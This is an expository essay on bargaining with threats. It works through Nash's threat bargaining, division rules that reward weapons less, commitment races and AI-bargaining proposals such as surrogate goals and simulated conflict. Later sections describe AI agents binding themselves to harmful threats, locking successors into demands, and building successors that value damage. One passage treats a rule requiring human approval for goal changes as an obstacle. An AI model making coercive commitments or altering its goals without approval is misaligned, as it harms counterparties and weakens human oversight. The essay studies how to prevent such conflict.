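The mathematician John Nash derived the even split from four requirements, listed in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). The deal must not depend on the units in which each side measures its payoffs, must waste nothing, must not change when options nobody would have chosen are removed, and must treat two sides in identical positions identically. The only rule that meets all four is to pick the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If Ada alone has armed and gets *x*, that product is (*x* − 55) × (85 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 70, where each side gains 15.

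The formula contains only the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. If each side lost 25 units in a fight instead of 15, Ada would still get 50 when neither had armed and 70 when only she had. She gains 5 units if Ben would lose 10 more in a fight, and also if she would lose 10 less, so protecting herself helps her as much as being able to hurt him.

Strength adds less to a side's share of a deal if a fight destroys a fixed proportion of the prize, as in one version of Skaperdas's model. Suppose 60 units survive a fight, whoever wins, and neither side has other losses. If only Ada has armed, she expects 42 from a fight and Ben expects 18, so she gets 62 in a deal. The same advantage in the odds is now worth 12 units instead of 20.

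### Harm that wins nothing

Arming for a contest raises Ada's disagreement payoff and lowers Ben's. Other capacities only cause damage. Ada might be able to wreck a machine that Ben owns, though doing so would leave her worse off too. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to cover threats like this. He assumed that the two sides could enforce any agreement they reached. Harsanyi explained at the 1994 Nobel seminar that players in such games can also make irrevocable threats.

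Suppose Ada and Ben would both get 0 without a deal, so they would split the 100 units 50–50. Ada now binds herself to wreck the machine unless they agree. Without a deal, Ben would then lose 30 units and Ada 6, so her share rises to ½(100 − 6 + 30) = 62, and Ben gets 38. In general, if carrying out a threat would make Ben lose *h* and Ada lose *c*, the threat moves the split in her favour by ½(*h* − *c*). She gains nothing if the two losses are equal, and gets a worse deal if hers is larger.

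This result depends more on the even split than the value of arming does. If Ada instead gets a fraction *β* of the surplus, her share is *βT* + (1 − *β*)*d*<sub>A</sub> − *βd*<sub>B</sub>, and the threat changes it by *βh* − (1 − *β*)*c*.

| Ada's part of the surplus | Gain from being the only one armed | Gain from the threat to harm |
|---|---|---|
| None (Ben makes a final offer) | 20 | −6 |
| A quarter | 20 | 3 |
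| Half | 20 | 12 |
| All (Ada makes a final offer) | 20 | 30 |

A better chance of winning raises Ada's disagreement payoff by 20 and lowers Ben's by 20, so she gains 20 however they divide the surplus. A power to harm helps her only if she has enough bargaining power, which in this example means getting more than a sixth of the surplus. If Ben makes the final offer, he can demand 6 units from her in return for a deal that spares her from carrying out her own threat. If Ada makes the final offer, she gets 130, because Ben gives up the whole 100 and adds 30 from his own resources. The theory assumes that both sides can make such payments freely.

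### How each side picks its threat

Ben may also have a threat. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe Nash's scheme as having two stages. Each side first declares what it will do if talks fail. The two then cooperate to maximize their total payoff and split the gains evenly. Both know that the split depends only on the difference between their disagreement payoffs, so Ada chooses the threat that maximizes her disagreement payoff minus Ben's, and Ben chooses the one that minimizes it.

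Suppose Ben can do damage that would cost Ada 20 units and himself 10. The table shows Ada's payoff minus Ben's if talks fail.

| | Ben walks away | Ben does damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada walks away** | 0 | −10 |
| **Ada does damage** | 24 | 14 |

Ada and Ben each do better to threaten damage, whatever the other threatens. The difference is therefore 14, and they settle on 57–43. In other games the best threat may be a random mixture of actions, but one side's loss in the contest over threats is always the other's gain. John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a single value, which Kohlberg and Neyman call δ. Ada gets ½(*T* + δ) and Ben gets ½(*T* − δ).

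This calculation gives Ada no reason to avoid severe threats. Suppose she could instead threaten an action that would make Ben lose 70 and her lose 45. If Ben has no threat, she gets 62.5 instead of 62, so she prefers the more severe threat. Carrying it out would destroy 115 units instead of 36. In Nash's theory the two sides always agree, so the threat's severity doesn't matter. But bargaining programs can fail to match, as in the earlier examples. If talks broke down by accident more than about 1.3 per cent of the time, and the deals stayed the same, Ada would do better with the milder threat.

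A threat is worth less the more it would harm the side that makes it. In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, Ada can accept an arrangement that gives her 1 and Ben 5, or 2 and 4 if Ben is more generous. She can also shut it down and leave both with 0. Her threat is to shut it down, because her payoff minus Ben's is then 0 and would otherwise be negative. With this difference, δ, at 0, they divide the 6 units 3–3. If shutting it down left her with −1 unless Ben had been generous, δ would fall to −1 and she would get only 2.5.

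An older method, from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, gives Ada 3.5 in both versions. It starts from the most that each side can guarantee for itself, which is 1 for Ada and 0 for Ben, and the extra cost changes neither number. Shapley himself wrote that the method does not distinguish threats that damage only the victim from threats that damage both sides. Kohlberg and Neyman show how much this matters for two firms that plan to fix prices and can each threaten to flood the market. Suppose the low-cost firm could make a profit of 100 as a monopolist and the high-cost firm 64. Shapley's method divides the joint profit of 100 equally, while Nash's gives the high-cost firm only 32 because flooding the market would hurt that firm more.

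Several other theorists proposed rules for bargaining with threats. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, showed that the main ones all give the same answer when two players can pay each other. They call this answer the cooperative-competitive value and calculate it by dividing a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. A player's value is the best result in the cooperative part plus the value of the competitive part.

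In their example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport with demand for 40 hot dogs a day and a beach with demand for 100. Sellers at the same place share the demand equally. The first seller earns $1 on each hot dog and the second earns $2.

| | Second seller at airport | Second seller at beach |
|---|---|---|
| **First seller at airport** | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| **First seller at beach** | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

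The best total is $240, with the first seller at the airport and the second at the beach. If they didn't cooperate, the first seller would do best relative to the second by also going to the beach, where the first would earn $50 and the second $100. The first seller therefore gets ½(240 + 50 − 100) = $95 and the second gets $145, so the second pays the first $55. The first seller's threat is ordinary competition, so under this theory a player can gain from a capacity to harm whether or not anyone would call its use an attack.

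Knowledge can also improve a player's position. Kalai and Kalai vary the example so that the beach has 200 customers on sunny days and none on cloudy days, the two are equally likely, and only the first seller knows the weather. If the sellers agree in advance to share this knowledge, their average total rises from $240 to $260. The whole gain goes to the first seller, whose value rises from $95 to $115, while the second's stays at $145.

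Under this theory, an extra available action never lowers a player's value, so a visible weapon cannot hurt its owner's bargaining position, leaving aside what it cost. This follows partly from the assumption that players choose their threats in advance and stand by them. Kalai and Kalai recommend the value to arbitrators as efficient and fair, but do not claim that it describes how people behave. "Fair" here takes each player's power to do damage as given, so Kohlberg and Neyman can use the same formula to estimate how large a bribe an official could extract.

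### When other agents can do the same

Kohlberg and Neyman extend the calculation to more than two players. For every group, they find the largest lead that its members can guarantee over everyone outside it. For each player, they average these leads over all groups of a given size that include the player, then average the results over all sizes.

One of their examples is an official who can approve projects, each worth 1 to its applicant and nothing to her. If she can approve every project, she gets half the value of each, just as she would with a single applicant. If she can approve only one of ten equally good projects, she gets ten elevenths of that project's value, because she can refuse any applicant and turn to another.

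Competition between those who make threats has the opposite effect. Suppose a regulator must either approve all of a large number of projects or reject them all. She gets about a quarter of their total value. If the projects need approval from two regulators, the two get about 42 per cent between them, but if approval from either is enough, they get only about 8 per cent. A visible power to block something is therefore worth much less when another agent can visibly allow it.

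### Strength that Ben cannot see

These calculations assume that Ben can see what Ada can do. If he can't, and he makes one final offer thinking there is an even chance that she has armed, he offers 55. Ada accepts that whether or not she has armed, so he keeps 45 for certain, compared with an average of 40 if he offers 35.

| | Armed Ada gets | Unarmed Ada gets | Ben gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
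| Ben cannot tell whether she has armed | 55 | 55 | 45 |
| Ben can tell | 55 | 35 | 55 |

While Ada's strength is hidden, being armed earns her nothing extra. Once Ben can see it, an armed Ada gets 20 units more than an unarmed one. The armed Ada's payoff is the same as before, but the unarmed Ada can no longer pass for armed, so Ben keeps the 20 units he used to give her.

An even split produces the same gap in a different way. When Ben cannot tell whether Ada has armed, his best estimate of her chance of winning is 0.6, so she gets 60 either way. When he can tell, she gets 70 if she has armed and 50 if she hasn't, so transparency now raises her payoff by 10 in the first case and lowers it by 10 in the second.

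Hidden strength is worthless to Ada only when Ben is cautious. At the 0.25 chance used earlier, he risks the low offer, and an armed Ada fights and ends up 20 units better off than an unarmed one. Transparency then prevents the fight but leaves that 20-unit advantage unchanged. How much transparency adds to the incentive to arm therefore depends partly on what Ben would have believed without it.

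### When Ben believes a threat

An opponent who sees a weapon may still not give in to a threat. Slantchev writes in *Military Threats* that a threat of force succeeds only if it convinces the opponent that the side making it is likely enough to use force, and makes fighting unpleasant enough compared with the concessions demanded.

An armed Ada meets the first condition without making any promise. If Ben offers her 40, she can expect 55 by fighting, so he knows she will fight. But once talks have failed, Ada would lose 6 units and gain nothing by wrecking Ben's machine, so she would rather leave it alone. If Ben expects this, her threat to wreck it has no effect and they split 50–50. If both think there is a probability *r* that she would carry it out, the threat is worth 12*r*, or 6 units at even odds.

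Kohlberg and Neyman point out the same gap in their example. Ada would lose 1 unit by carrying out her threat to shut down the arrangement, so a theorist who looks only for equilibria would dismiss the threat and predict that she gets 1 and Ben gets 5. In Nash's theory she gets 3, and the extra 2 units depend on her being able to bind herself to carrying out the threat.

Code transparency could supply this missing belief. If Ben can read Ada's code and see that it will wreck his machine unless they agree, and Ada cannot replace that code, he has no reason to doubt the threat. States have had to spend much more to make their threats believable. Slantchev argues that military moves such as mobilising troops can convince an opponent and even lower the risk of war, but that a powerful state may have to mobilise far more force than the dispute seems to justify. The expense can persuade leaders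 that fighting would be easier than coercion. An agent that could show its code would avoid most of that expense, and so might make threats over smaller matters.

Nash required both players to bind themselves to their threats. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, made this voluntary. With two players there is still an equilibrium in which both choose to be bound and agree on Nash's solution. Ada's and Ben's threats show why. Neither would carry out its threat unless bound to it, so the deals are as follows, with Ada's share first:

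| | Ben binds himself | Ben does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada binds herself** | 57–43 | 62–38 |
| **Ada does not** | 45–55 | 50–50 |

Ada and Ben each do better by binding themselves to their threats, whatever the other does. Ben would prefer that neither could, but if Ada has bound herself, he gains 5 units by doing the same. Together they gain nothing, since every deal adds up to 100. If they then failed to agree, they would lose 66 more units than if neither were bound. A review of Mao's paper notes that the result can fail with three players, in an example where they must announce whether they will be bound before they choose their threats.

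Ada may also be believed if she expects to bargain with Ben again. Suppose that if she backs down now, she will lose the extra 12 units in the next round, and that she values a payoff in the next round at nine tenths of the same payoff today. She would then lose 10.8 units by backing down and only 6 by carrying out the threat. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply Nash's reasoning to repeated games in which players can sign contracts, and conclude that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's single encounter.

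The next table shows how the two kinds of transparency affect Ada's share in a single encounter. It assumes an even split based on what Ben knows. When he can't see whether Ada has the capacity to harm him, he thinks there is a 0.5 chance that she does. When he can't read her code, he assumes that she won't give up 6 units just to hurt him. When he can read it, he finds that she is bound to wreck his machine if she can.

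| What Ben can verify | Armed for a contest | Not armed | Able to wreck the machine | Not able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Her capabilities | 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Her code | 60 | 60 | 56 | 56 |
| Both | 70 | 50 | 62 | 50 |

Capability transparency is enough to reward the power to win a contest, but rewarding a power that only does harm also takes code transparency. Code transparency alone rewards bluffing. If Ada can't touch the machine, she loses nothing by committing to wreck it if she can, and Ben gives her 6 units because he can't rule out that she is able to. Ben would have a strong reason to ask for an inspection. So would Ada if she really could wreck the machine, because proof would raise her share from 56 to 62.

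The table treats the two kinds of transparency as separate, but they may be hard to separate in practice because Ada's code might reveal her capabilities. Ben might also be able to bind himself in ways that reduce what she gains from threats.

### Harm in a game between programs

In a program game, a power to harm lowers the victim's minimax payoff, and so lowers the least the victim can get in any deal the programs can sustain. If neither agent is armed, the programs can support any split that gives Ada between 35 and 65. If Ada can also wreck the machine, her program can punish Ben by fighting and wrecking it, which leaves him with 35 − 30 = 5. Her own minimum is still 35, because Ben has no new way to hurt her, so the programs can now support any share for Ada between 35 and 95.

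Ada won't necessarily get 95. The folk theorem supports 50–50 just as it did before, along with 36–64, which is nearly the worst deal for her. The weapon adds deals that favour her, but it doesn't remove any of the old ones or make any of them more likely. An even split of the surplus still gives her 62, because carrying out the threat in a fight would leave her with 29 and Ben with 5.

The two approaches also treat the cost of the threat differently. If wrecking the machine cost Ada 60 units instead of 6, Ben's floor would still be 5, because her program would be committed to doing it whatever the cost. The folk theorem would therefore allow the same deals. Under Nash's formula, the threat would change Ada's share by ½(30 − 60) = −15, so she wouldn't make it. Minimax payoffs leave out what a punishment costs the punisher, a weakness Shapley noticed in his own method.

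A wider range of deals also gives the two programs more ways to name different splits, and a mismatch now does more damage. Because her program wrecks the machine as well as fighting, they end up with 34 units in total instead of 70.

Kalai and Kalai see this abundance of equilibria as a reason for game theory to recommend one of them, and offer their value as a natural choice. They also design a procedure that leads to it, with an arbitrator:

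1. Each player says whether it will take part and hands over a sealed envelope. The envelope names the action it will take if the other refuses and reports anything it knows privately.
2. If either refuses, both carry out the actions they named.
3. If both take part, they open the envelopes and choose the actions that give the highest total.
4. They divide that total equally, then adjust the result by half the difference between the payoffs that the actions in the envelopes would have produced.

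If only Ada could do harm, she would write in her envelope that she will wreck the machine. Ben would take part, and they would divide the 100 units 62–38. Each player also does best to report its private knowledge honestly, because an honest report makes the total larger and the adjustment in the last step doesn't depend on the report. Kalai and Kalai note that the players could follow the procedure without an arbitrator. Two programs that can read each other seem well suited to this.

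However, the players may not use the procedure. Kalai and Kalai prove that any equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when the procedure is available, with both players refusing to take part. The fourth step also requires everyone to learn afterwards what payoffs each possible combination of actions would have produced. That is reasonable when payoffs depend on weather or market prices, but not when they depend on private satisfaction, such as the pleasure someone takes in owning a work of art. The requirement would also fail for Ada and Ben if neither could verify how much the other minded losing a machine.

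## Decision rules that pay less for threats

Ada gains 20 units from being the only one armed because she and Ben split the surplus evenly. If they used a rule that depended less on what each could do in a fight, she would gain less from weapons and have less reason to buy them. Governments can announce such a rule, but their rivals can't be sure they will keep to it. If Ada could read Ben's code before buying weapons, she would know which rule he was bound to use.

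### Three rules for the same prize

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two agents who claim the same land. Each first divides its labour between guns and farming. They then fight for all the land or divide it peacefully. Fighting destroys nothing in this model, but each extra field adds less to a farm's output than the one before, so half the land for certain is worth more than an even chance of all of it.

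The rules they compared rely on two reference points, the disagreement point and the ideal point. The ideal point consists of the most each agent could get from a deal that left the other no worse off than a fight would.

- The split-the-surplus rule gives both agents the same gain over their disagreement payoffs.
- The equal-sacrifice rule makes both fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount.
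- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves both the same fraction of the way from their disagreement payoffs to their ideal payoffs.

In Ada and Ben's original problem, the choice of rule makes no difference. If only Ada has armed, her ideal payoff is 85 and Ben's is 45, and all three rules give her 70. Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas (2012), in *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming*, note that symmetric rules like these always give the same result when every unit one side gives up is worth one unit to the other.

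To make the rules give different results, suppose that *x* units are worth 10√*x* points to whoever holds them, so all 100 units are worth 100 points and 50 units are worth about 71. Suppose also that the only downside of a fight is the risk of losing everything. If only Ada has armed, a fight is worth 70 points to her and 30 to Ben. Ben would accept as few as 9 units, which would leave Ada with 91 units, worth 95 points. Ada would accept as few as 49, which would leave Ben with 51 units, worth 71 points. The ideal payoffs are therefore 95 for Ada and 71 for Ben.

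| Rule | Ada's units if only she has armed | Ada's points | Ben's points | Ada's gain from arming alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 77 | 87.8 | 47.8 | 17.1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 71 | 84.4 | 53.6 | 13.7 |
| Equal sacrifice | 67 | 81.7 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Now suppose that arming lowers an agent's score by 12 points. Under the first two rules in the table, each agent does better by arming, whatever the other does. Both arm, still divide the units 50–50, and end up with 58.7 points each instead of 70.7. Under equal sacrifice, arming alone gains Ada slightly less than 12 points, so if neither has armed, neither wants to start. But if Ben has already armed, Ada gains 13 points by arming too, so it is also stable for both to arm.

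Equal sacrifice rewards weapons less because it uses the disagreement point only to work out the ideal payoffs. Ada's weapons open a gap of 40 points between the two disagreement payoffs but only 24 between the two ideal payoffs, because at her ideal point she already has most of the units and another one is worth little to her. In Anbarci and colleagues' full model, guns also use up labour. Under equal sacrifice, the lost labour lowers the ideal payoff of the agent who acquired the guns, while under split-the-surplus it shrinks a surplus that both agents share.

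Anbarci and colleagues proved that two identical agents buy the most guns under split-the-surplus and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Identical agents get half the land under every rule, so both do best under the rule that leads to the fewest guns. In numerical examples with different kinds of agents, equal sacrifice usually remained best for both. When the agents were very unequal, or the land didn't matter much, sometimes no rule was best for both.

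They think this may explain why diplomats condemn threats while their governments keep buying weapons. Condemning threats could help maintain a norm against rewarding them, which would save both sides money even if they still arm to some extent.

### When both sides need a trading partner

In some cases a division rule can remove all reason to arm. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) adds trade to this kind of model. Two countries dispute a resource, each makes a different good from its share, and each wants both goods. War would end trade. The gains from trade depend on σ, which measures how easily one good can replace the other. When σ is low, the countries need each other's goods.

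The researchers also included Nash's rule, which no longer matches an even split of the surplus here, because the countries cannot pass payoffs to each other one for one. If each starts with 100 units of the resource and can turn any of it into arms, their equations give these amounts of arming per country:

| | Large gains from trade (σ = 1.6) | Smaller gains from trade (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice | 0 | 31 |
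| Nash's rule | 7 | 37 |
| Split the surplus | 0 or 24 | 41 |
| War | 50 | 50 |

At a σ of 1.6, half the resource with trade is worth about 1.6 times as much as all of it without trade. Even a country that could choose the division would leave its neighbour a good share, because it needs someone to trade with. Its ideal payoff doesn't depend on who is stronger, so under equal sacrifice weapons can't improve its deal. This holds whenever σ is 2 or less. Split-the-surplus can also support a peace without arms when σ is between 1.5 and 2, but an armed peace is also stable in that range. Nash's rule always leads to some arming, because a stronger country always gets a slightly larger share.

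Garfinkel and Syropoulos warn that their model covers a single round. If the countries had to negotiate again later and could not bind themselves in advance, war might again become attractive as a way to remove a rival permanently.

### How far a norm can ignore weapons

Two agents might agree to go further and give weapons no weight at all. Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas tested this with a simpler rule, in which each agent's share of the prize is *b* times its fraction of the total arms, plus (1 − *b*)/2. The split depends only on arms when *b* is 1 and is always even when *b* is 0.

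Each agent then spends *b*/4 of the disputed prize on arms. With 100 units at stake, each spends 25 when *b* is 1. If a fight would destroy 30 of the 100 units, the standard bargaining rules correspond to a *b* of 0.7, and each agent spends 17.5. When *b* is 0, neither agent should spend anything.

However, a *b* of 0 is stable only if a fight would destroy at least half the prize, because in this model any weapon always beats an unarmed opponent. If a fight would leave 70 units, Ada could buy one cheap weapon, reject the 50 units the norm gives her and take all 70. In that case, the norm is stable only if *b* is at least 0.08, and at 0.08 each agent spends about 2 units on weapons. Garfinkel and colleagues add that an even split which ignores weapons becomes harder to sustain as more parties join the dispute.

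They take *b* as given and suggest that it might come from a history of peace or the example of other societies. Readable code could supply it more directly. But code that binds an agent to a rule of division doesn't stop the other agent from refusing the division and fighting.

### An agent that never pays

Ben could also bind himself never to give in to threats, and let Ada see that he has. Suppose she could threaten to wreck his machine, which would cost him 30 units and her 6. If Ben gives in, she gets 62 instead of 50. If his code offers only a 50–50 split, carrying out the threat leaves her with −6. She does better to take the 50, so she has no reason to threaten him.

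The threat gains her 12 units if he pays and loses her 56 if he refuses, so on average she loses by making it whenever the chance of refusal is, in her view, above about 18 per cent.

Ben's refusal has the same weakness as Ada's threat, because he would rather not carry it out when the time comes. If Ada has bound herself to wreck the machine unless he pays, he gets 38 by paying and −30 by refusing. Each position is believable only if the agent can't abandon it, and code transparency helps both agents equally to show this.

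People sometimes punish others at their own expense. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. People typically reject unfair splits, although even a small share is better than nothing. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2019) suggests that AI systems might behave similarly if humans help run them, or if they pick up such habits by training alongside other agents.

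Refusing to pay has a lower average payoff when some opponents make threats anyway. They may not have read Ben's code, may have misread it, or may want a reputation for carrying out their threats. Suppose every opponent would threaten Ben if he were known to pay, but only a fraction *f* would if he were known to refuse. Paying gives him 38 every time. Refusing gives him 50 when nobody threatens him and −30 when somebody does, so refusing is better on average only if *f* is below 0.15. An agent that meets many careless or stubborn opponents may do better to pay.

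### Threats and outside options

Ben can't apply the same policy to everything Ada might do if talks fail, because sometimes she has a better alternative than the deal he offers. A natural way to tell a threat from an outside option is to ask whether she would still take the action if she knew it could not change his behaviour. By this test, wrecking the machine is a threat, but fighting is an outside option once she has armed, because she would choose it over a guaranteed offer of 50.

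The table compares four rules that Ben's code might follow when he is unarmed. Only the last column includes Ada's 12 units of arming costs.

| What Ben's code offers Ada | Ada gets if unarmed | Ada gets if armed | Ben gets if Ada is armed | Her gain from arming, after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An even split of the surplus | 50 | 70 | 30 | 8 |
| Only what a fight is worth to her | 35 | 55 | 45 | 8 |
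| Half, or what a fight is worth if that is more | 50 | 55 | 45 | −7 |
| Always half | 50 | 55 (by fighting) | 15 | −7 |

The third rule does best against an Ada who can arm. If she arms, it offers her just enough to prevent a fight, so arming raises her share by only 5 units, less than it costs. This works partly because the rule offers an unarmed Ada more than the 35 units she would accept. The second rule always offers her the least she will accept, which restores the full 20-unit reward for arming. If both agents followed the third rule, neither would arm and each would keep 50 units, compared with 38 if both split the surplus evenly, because both would then arm.

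A rule that always offers half also discourages arming, but only if Ada reads it before she buys weapons. If she has already bought them, she fights, and Ben gets 15 instead of 45.

This leaves open whether weapons themselves count as a threat. Ada wouldn't buy them if she knew that they could not improve Ben's offer, because 55 − 12 is less than 50. Her weapons are therefore a means of pressure if judged before she arms, although afterwards they give her a real alternative to the deal. The third rule also stops working if arming takes far fewer units. If it took only 3, for example, she would arm for the extra 5.

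The test also requires Ben to know what Ada wants. If she valued destroying his machine at more than the 6 units it cost her, wrecking it would count as an outside option. An agent that could choose its successor's goals might therefore build one that liked doing damage. The line between threats and outside options is even harder to draw in ordinary commerce. Kalai and Kalai's hot-dog sellers, for example, threaten only to compete.

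The ROSE value, proposed in online discussions about AI alignment, is a general rule of division intended as a threat-resistant alternative to the cooperative-competitive value. It is meant to give a player no credit for harmful actions that the player would choose only for their effect on the other side. The agents would still have to agree to use this rule, and either might gain by committing to a different one first.

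### The race to commit

Visible refusal protects Ben only if his code binds him before Ada commits to a demand. As in the program games, both agents therefore have a reason to commit early, and they may do so at the same time.

Economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, describe a model based on one by Vincent Crawford (1982). Here is a version for Ada and Ben, when neither is armed and each currently holds 50 units:

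1. Each decides whether to pay a small cost to try to bind itself to a larger demand. The attempt succeeds with probability *q*.
2. If only one succeeds, it can demand 65, and the other accepts 35 rather than fight.
3. If both succeed, their demands are incompatible and they fight.
4. If neither succeeds, they keep 50 each.

When *q* is 0.5, Ada gains 7.5 units on average by trying if Ben doesn't try, and 3.75 if he does. If trying uses up less than 3.75 units, both try. They then fight a quarter of the time, and each averages 46.25 units instead of 50, before subtracting what trying uses up. Neither wants a fight, but each risks one because the other might give way.

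More reliable commitments can make this worse. When *q* is 0.9, trying to commit is still worthwhile against an opponent who is also trying, provided the attempt itself lowers the agent's payoff by less than 1.35 units. The two then fight 81 per cent of the time and average about 38 units each. Code transparency could easily make commitments more reliable and also reduce the payoff lost in attempting them. When *q* is exactly 1, an agent gains nothing by trying if the other is also certain to commit, so one of them should hold back, but the model doesn't determine which.

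Baliga and Sjöström also show that costlier wars can be more likely. Suppose each agent's cost of trying is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 units, with *q* at 0.5. If a fight costs each agent 15 units, they fight about 7 per cent of the time. If it costs them 25 each, a successful demand rises to 75, more agents try, and they fight about 15 per cent of the time. Better weapons can therefore make fights both more damaging and more likely, even when the balance between the two sides stays the same.

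Thomas Schelling, whom Baliga and Sjöström quote, compared this to haggling by letter. Each party is bound once it signs but learns of the other's letter only when it arrives. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) gives an equivalent example with AI systems. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

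In Crawford's model the agents can commit only to fixed demands, but AI agents could use conditional commitments. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda proposes that each agent bind itself to carry out a threat only if the other refuses a particular split, chosen so that both expect to do better than they would in the race. This fails if they choose different splits or disagree slightly about each other's payoffs. The agenda suggests committing instead to a longer bargaining procedure, such as a series of alternating offers, which would tolerate small differences better than a single proposal.

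### Choosing not to look

When two agents race to commit, being able to read the other's commitments can be a disadvantage. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) builds this into a model of two agents who prepare before they bargain. At any moment during preparation, an agent can commit to a limit on its future behaviour, open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend time thinking and developing new abilities. Preparation ends when each agent knows which program the other will use to bargain.

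Suppose Ada wants to use a careful conditional program but can't yet prove that she is bound to it. Ben might use the delay to commit to a demand of 65, expecting her to see it and give way. He gains from this only if his commitment can influence her, so she could close her channel, let him know that she has, and reopen it once she is able to commit.

But Ben may do the same. If both stop looking and commit to more than half, they fight, even though neither hid anything about its strength. DiGiovanni calls the tactic risky for this reason. The tactic also makes transparency partly a choice, because Ada benefits when Ben can read her commitments but may prefer not to read his.

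DiGiovanni's model is qualitative, so he doesn't calculate how often this would happen. Unlike most models in this field, his doesn't assume that the agents commit simultaneously or that they reach an equilibrium. He sees dropping the equilibrium assumption as an important starting point for a theory of AI bargaining, since two agents with mistaken beliefs about each other's commitments may not reach one. He does assume that every commitment is fully credible, that neither agent has private information and that only two agents interact, so neither has to worry about its reputation with others.

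### Making failed threats harmless

If some threats will be carried out whatever the agents do, the agents could try to limit the damage. One way is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how they bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in 2022. The improvement works with whatever demands the agents would have made, so they don't have to agree on a fair division.

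One example is a surrogate goal. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Ben could bargain through an agent that treats the deletion of a worthless file exactly as it would treat the loss of his machine. He could also make the file slightly easier to attack, so that Ada would lose 5 units instead of 6 by deleting it. Ada would then prefer to threaten the file. If talks failed, she would delete it and Ben would lose nothing he values.

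Another example is simulated conflict. The agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they run a simulation of the fight and accept its result. Ada and Ben would save the 30 units that a real fight destroys. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent.

Neither method reduces what Ada gains from being able to threaten Ben. With the surrogate goal, the formula for dividing the surplus gives her ½(100 − 5 + 30) = 62.5 units, slightly more than the 62 she got by threatening the machine. Ben's agent has to concede as readily as before, or Ada would have no reason to switch targets. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda warns that the reasoning could repeat, with Ben adopting a second surrogate goal to protect the first. Each new target has to cost Ada less to threaten than the last. If her cost fell to 0, she would get 65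 units.

Simulated conflict can even increase the reward for arming. In the earlier case, Ben thinks there is a 0.25 chance that Ada has armed and risks an offer of 35. If she has armed, she refuses, and a real fight is worth 55 to her, 20 more than she would get unarmed. A simulated fight is worth 70 to her because neither side suffers the losses of a real one, so the reward for arming rises to 35. If the two would have fought whether or not she had armed, for instance because they had locked in incompatible demands, the reward stays at 20.

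DiGiovanni treats the unchanged balance of power as an advantage. Adopting one of these methods doesn't lower an agent's demands, which would make it easier to exploit, or raise them, which would make conflict more likely. Because the balance of power stays the same, agents that want less arming would also need something else, such as a rule that rewards weapons less.

However, the agents might bargain harder when failure does less damage. Suppose Ben thinks there is an even chance that Ada has armed. With real fights, he offers a safe 55 and keeps 45. With simulated fights, he could offer 35 and expect 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 30 = 47.5. Ada would then average 52.5 instead of 55, so she would refuse to take part in simulations.

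She would agree only if Ben could show that her participation doesn't affect his demands. DiGiovanni describes two ways to define this. Under participation independence, Ben demands the same amount whether or not Ada takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, he demands what he would have demanded if he had known from the start that she wouldn't take part. An agent can satisfy the first condition but not the second. For example, Ben might expect Ada to take part, set his demand at 60, and keep it there even if she doesn't, though he would have demanded 50 had he known she wouldn't.

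DiGiovanni cites a 2024 paper he wrote with colleagues that gives conditions under which agents that commit simultaneously each prefer to take part in a safe Pareto improvement. The agents must be able to verify how the other would have acted in other circumstances, and must not expect opponents who refuse to take part to bargain harder against those who do. He thinks both assumptions need more work. A later post, listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, describes two further obstacles. Taking part might signal something about how aggressive an agent is, and the agents may disagree about which improvement to use. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) shows that deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings, though efficient algorithms exist for others.

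DiGiovanni argues that a surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. Someone who would really suffer from a threat has a reason not to provoke one with excessive demands, which an agent that only pretends to care may lack. Developers could also accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. For example, a rule that an AI must never change its goals without human approval would stop it from adopting one in a crisis when it could not reach anyone to ask.

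## Arming in the open and arming in secret

If no rule discounts weapons and no treaty limits them, Ada's decision to arm depends partly on what Ben will know when they bargain. Visible weapons can get her a better deal, but they also let Ben respond, perhaps by attacking before she has finished arming. Suppose that weapons work equally well in a fight whether or not Ben knows about them, so that open and secret arming differ only in what he knows.

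### Ben makes one offer

In the earlier examples, Ben started by assuming a 0.25 chance that Ada had armed. That chance should depend on whether she would choose to arm. Suppose only Ada can arm, for 12 units, and Ben then makes one final offer.

If Ben can see her weapons, he offers 55 when she has them and 35 when she doesn't. Arming leaves her with 55 − 12 = 43, which is more than 35, so she always arms and they never fight.

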